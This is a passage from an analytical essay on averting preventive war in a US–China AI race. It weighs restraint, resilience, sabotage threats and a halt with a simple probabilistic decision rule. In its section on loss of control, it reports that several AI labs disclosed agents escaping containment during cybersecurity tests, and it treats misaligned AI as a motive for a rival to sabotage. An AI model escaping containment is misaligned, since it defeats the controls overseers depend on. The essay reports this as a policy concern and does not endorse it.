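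It also matters which country becomes more resilient. Protecting American data centres would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but would leave China just as exposed to a decisive American advantage. China could itself lower q by making its submarines, missile launchers and command systems harder to destroy. Mazarr's aim of mutual confidence requires both countries to feel secure, so the United States would have to tolerate some Chinese military improvements that it would normally try to counter.

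The transition could be dangerous too, because if Chinese leaders saw that American data centres would be much harder to attack in a year, they might attack before the work was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. They also think that protecting AI projects against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that it would make a company less competitive. Mazarr would reply that rivals will be tempted to attack for as long as the projects are vulnerable. The United States could reduce the danger by adding protection early and gradually, while Chinese leaders still thought that a decisive advantage was far off.

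Mazarr's strategy gives resilience a wider purpose because he expects many of the threats from advanced AI to come from terrorists, criminals or malfunctioning systems. He wants stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice in running essential services when parts of them fail. A July 2026 RAND paper likewise treats resilience as a source of national advantage, and draws on civil defence and on American preparations for terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. These measures would do little to change whether China decides to attack an AI project, but they might stop an American president from mistaking an accident or a criminal attack for the start of a war.

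Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could keep up. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers might have better tools for a time. For instance, a country that could eventually patch every weakness in its power grid might still suffer a disastrous attack before it finished.

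## What restraint costs, and how it fits with the alternatives

Governments can combine these strategies, and probably will. A country that defends its data centres is also likely to threaten anyone who attacks them, and may try to calm its rivals at the same time. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack into three approaches:

- *Protect and preempt:* make an attack unlikely to succeed, by defending, hiding or duplicating its targets, or by destroying the attacker's weapons first.
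- *Threaten and respond:* make an attack too costly, by promising to retaliate.
- *Reassure and reward:* make peace look better than attacking.

In the decision rule, protection lowers s, retaliation raises c, and reassurance lowers t or adds to what China would gain from peace. A promise of restraint is a form of reassurance.

Each approach has a weakness that the others might cover. A country has to pay for protection in advance, even if no one ever attacks, and an attacker can pick whatever weak point remains. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a leading AI project deep underground could raise its cost to several hundred billion dollars. Retaliation looks cheaper, because the United States already maintains armed forces to deter China. But Mueller notes that a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to ruin the leader's, so a threat to hit back at Chinese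 data centres might not be enough. Threats can also fail against desperate leaders, such as those who took Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. Reassurance addresses the desperation itself, but Mueller suspects that, for now, it is a more promising approach for the United States to take with other countries than with China.

### Rules for reassurance

Mueller offers three rules of thumb. First, reputations change slowly, because foreign analysts can almost always find something that fits their existing suspicions. Second, when a government's actions don't match its words, analysts will believe the actions. Third, racing hard to build AI may make a country harder to trust, but holding back won't necessarily make it much easier to trust.

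A state can also reassure a rival by staying vulnerable to punishment, but only if the rival believes it could punish the state severely enough. Nuclear weapons made this easy, and Mueller thinks AI might make societies vulnerable enough to have a similar effect. Deliberately making the American AI industry vulnerable would be harder, since it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies that would have to agree.

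Finally, rewards have credibility problems too, because a government can cut off trade or abandon a settlement. They work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. A single large payment from the United States for not attacking would give China no reason to stay at peace once it had the money, whereas a yearly supply of AI-designed medicines would give it a new reason every year. But such a supply restrains the country that receives it, so it would not stop an American president who had decided to trample China and no longer cared whether China was satisfied.

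### Where the approaches conflict

A state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that q is 50 percent, V_B is 100, c is 20, and an attack on American data centres has a 50 percent chance of working. China then waits as long as it puts the chance of trampling at 80 percent or less. If the United States removed its defences as a gesture of goodwill and the attack's chance of success rose to 90 percent, that limit would fall to about 44 percent. If China had put the chance of trampling at 60 percent, it would have waited before the gesture but would attack afterwards, unless the gesture lowered its estimate by more than 15 percentage points.

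Exposure could still help if China expected it to last, because China would then feel less pressure to attack at once. The 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that mutual threats of sabotage would also be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them.

Mueller identifies other conflicts. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion, but it also makes the rival better at attacking. Threats of retaliation require weapons that could also be used for a first strike. A state that sabotages its rival's military AI, even in self-defense, looks as if it is preparing for war.

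Some measures avoid these conflicts. Better methods for tracing cyberattacks make threats of retaliation more believable, and they also protect China from American retaliation for something a third country did. Spare power supplies and backup copies of models threaten nobody, and they are useful even if no state ever attacks, since accidents and criminals can also shut down a data centre. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) explores scenarios in which even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive edges, an argument that will appeal more to American officials than to Chinese ones.

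Mueller also recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces, at least while its rival feels insecure. The government would give up almost nothing by doing this, but it has much less influence over such claims than companies that attract investors by promising a revolution. His other advice is to look for shared interests through dialogue with China. Daniel Remler of CNAS (2026) wants Washington to treat that dialogue as part of its competition with China. The two aims are partly compatible, but the talks will reassure Chinese officials less if they think Washington is using them to beat China.

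### Alarm, extortion, nervous allies and misplaced trust

Like a new reporting rule for secret programmes, any announced limit on AI weapons could suggest that such weapons are close. In the decision rule, the chance that China is trampled is q × t, so a limit helps only if the fall in t outweighs the rise in q. If the limit cut t from 60 to 40 percent but raised q from 30 to 45 percent, the chance would stay at 18 percent. If the announcement were only weak evidence, as Patell and Guest expect, and raised q to just 33 percent, the chance would fall to about 13 percent. The United States could reduce the alarm further by adopting limits early, in a routine revision of its rules, because a sudden change a week after a secret breakthrough would be much stronger evidence to China.

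A state that can bind itself may also face demands to bind itself further. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, which would create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation. An American negotiator can now truthfully answer some Chinese demands by saying that no promise about the distant future would be believable. Better commitment devices would take that excuse away, so China would gain by seeming frightened even if it wasn't.

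The best defence against further Chinese demands is to choose devices that can back only the promise the United States wants to make. A deposit of AI chips could back a promise about anything, including Taiwan or trade, whereas a lock that keeps a weapon out of Chinese airspace is useful for little else. Successful reassurance also weakens later demands. Once China no longer expects to be overpowered, it has no reason to attack out of fear of American AI, so its threats to attack unless it gets more are less believable. China could still have other reasons to fight over Taiwan.

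American allies would worry instead about their own protection. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear reply to a Chinese attack would threaten China's survival. Officials in Tokyo might wonder whether an American promise never to threaten China's survival had cancelled that protection. Calling the promise "restraint" would not help, because CSIS describes a grand strategy of the same name that would replace some traditional alliances with looser economic partnerships.

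The United States could answer that its promise rules out only unprovoked use of a decisive advantage, so it could still defend its allies. That exception might reassure Tokyo, but Beijing would fear that a president could use it as an excuse to attack. Mueller suggests that even a multinational AI project that excluded China could reassure Beijing if American allies seemed likely to have a moderating influence. This might help with both problems, because allies with a say in how the United States used its strongest systems would know what it had promised and could object if it broke its word. But Beijing might not find Japan a convincing moderator, and the American government would have to accept the delay of consulting its allies.

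China might also exploit American restraint by catching up while the United States held back. The promise itself creates little of this danger, because it doesn't require American companies to slow down, and if China pulled ahead, the United States would lose nothing by promising not to misuse an advantage it no longer had. The danger comes from the measures that support the promise, since inspections could reveal secrets and chips in a foreign data centre could be out of reach in a crisis. The United States could make those measures reciprocal, or let them expire if China overtook it, and still keep the promise.

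False reassurance would hurt China most, because China might pass up its last chance to act and then face an aggressive US president. That is another reason to prefer a promise that binds whoever is in office. US officials might also wrongly conclude that China felt safe, and so neglect to protect their data centres. That risk is a good reason to pay for protection even when the diplomacy seems to be going well.

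### Fear that the leader will lose control

Even if Chinese leaders were certain that the United States would never use AI against them, they could still have a reason to attack, because they might expect American engineers to lose control of their AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as a threat to a rival's survival, just as they do an AI that stays under control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals of its own, as a possible motive for sabotage.

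The decision rule can include this fear. Let L be the chance that American AI escapes control and destroys China, as distinct from the chance that the American government does so on purpose. If an attack would prevent either disaster equally well, China attacks when:

s × (q × t + L) × V_B > c

If V_B is 100, c is 20 and an attack is sure to work, China would attack if L were above 20 percent, even if t were zero. If s and q are both 50 percent, an L of 10 percent would lower the highest tolerable chance of trampling from 80 to 60 percent. The United States would then have to be more convincing about its intentions to make up for a danger unrelated to those intentions.

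Some people who build these systems think the danger is at least that large. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at over 10 percent. That figure is one person's judgement and is not specific to American AI, but Chinese analysts can read it. According to CNAS, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, and Chinese analysts can read those disclosures too. Mazarr had warned in February that AI models might start causing harm spontaneously within months.

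Biddle is sceptical of the doomsday predictions, which he finds vague, and thinks a mistake by people using AI is a more immediate danger. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The AI had not escaped anyone's control. A promise to respect China's sovereignty would not have prevented the mistake, because the officials believed they were responding to a real threat.

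Fear of an accident might not lead to war, because an attack on American laboratories would remove the danger only if nobody else built the same kind of AI. If Chinese laboratories took the same risks two years later, China would have fought a war only to delay the danger. A government that sincerely feared an accident would also have to restrain its own companies, and it might then prefer an agreement to an attack.

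To reduce this fear, the United States would have to show that it was both competent and well-meaning. It could let Chinese experts see how American laboratories contain dangerous models during tests, which would probably reveal less about how to build such models than letting them inspect the models. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with others, because a race encourages both sides to neglect it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can keep meaningful control over their future alongside AI only if rival states are stable enough to let them build the necessary institutions. They think this stability also depends on people keeping that control.

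If China were ahead, American leaders might have more reason to fear an accident, because outsiders would probably learn less about failures there. The four companies that disclosed escapes in 2026 were all American. But China would have fewer allies that might object to its promise because they depended on its protection.

### Comparing the strategies in three situations

The table adds the fear of an accident to the strengths and weaknesses of restraint and its four alternatives.

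| Strategy | What it could achieve | Main way of failing | Effect on the danger of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | A rival feels safe enough to wait even if it falls behind | The promise does not bind the government that gains the advantage | None by itself |
| Sabotage threats | The leader slows down although nobody trusts anyone | A false alarm or an ignored warning leads to war | Lower if the leader slows down |
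| Balance | Neither side can overpower the other | Fast progress opens a gap before anyone can close it | Higher if more laboratories run the same systems |
| A halt | Nobody builds the most dangerous AI | A country cheats, or the agreement collapses | Much lower while the halt lasts |
| Resilience | Attacks fail, and both sides can still retaliate | Defences arrive too late or look like preparation for a breakout | Less damage, but no fewer accidents |

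Suppose Chinese leaders are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage in six months, and that an attack would stop it. Patell and Guest admit that a believable promise would be difficult in this case and might need technical breakthroughs. Six months is too short to develop trustworthy chip monitors, build new submarines or bury data centres. Sabotage threats would be at their most dangerous, because China would believe it was about to lose its last chance to act. The United States could still pause the project, at least for a while, and let inspectors confirm that the main data centres were idle. A pause would give both governments time to arrange something more lasting, such as stronger limits on how the United States could use the finished system, but a president who was sure of winning would be the least willing to order one.

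**A probable but uncertain lead.** Restraint helps most when q is around 50 percent, because modest evidence of good intentions may then be enough to dissuade China from attacking. Resilience can help as much. In the earlier example, where a missile strike has a 50 percent chance of success, cutting that to 40 percent would make the strike pointless even if China were certain of American hostility. Cheap cyberattacks would still be worth trying at much lower odds, so the United States would also need to improve China's view of American intentions. A halt might also be easier to negotiate while neither country knew who would win the race.

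In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps considers a long period of ambiguity the main danger, since each side could misjudge the other. She argues that faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's argument is a good reason for a strategy of restraint to prioritize openness over speeches, but hurrying would leave less time to make AI safe or to build the mechanisms that restraint requires.

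**Near parity with gradual progress.** Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. Even a country that was briefly ahead would not know how long its lead would last, so it would have less reason to gamble on using it. Drawing on his work on nuclear deterrence, Fearon similarly sees less need for extreme measures against a rival's AGI. He worries more about individuals and small groups who could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Resilience suits this situation best and, as Frelinger and Mueller intend, depends least on any forecast. Sabotage threats could create a crisis where none existed. A halt would give up a lot to prevent a war that was already unlikely, although the danger of losing control of AI might still justify it.

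Chip deposits and automatic penalties would make little sense between equals. Less demanding forms of restraint would still be worth starting, because reputations change slowly and parity might not last. If one country later pulled ahead, a no-first-strike order it had followed for ten years would be better evidence than one its leader had signed that week.
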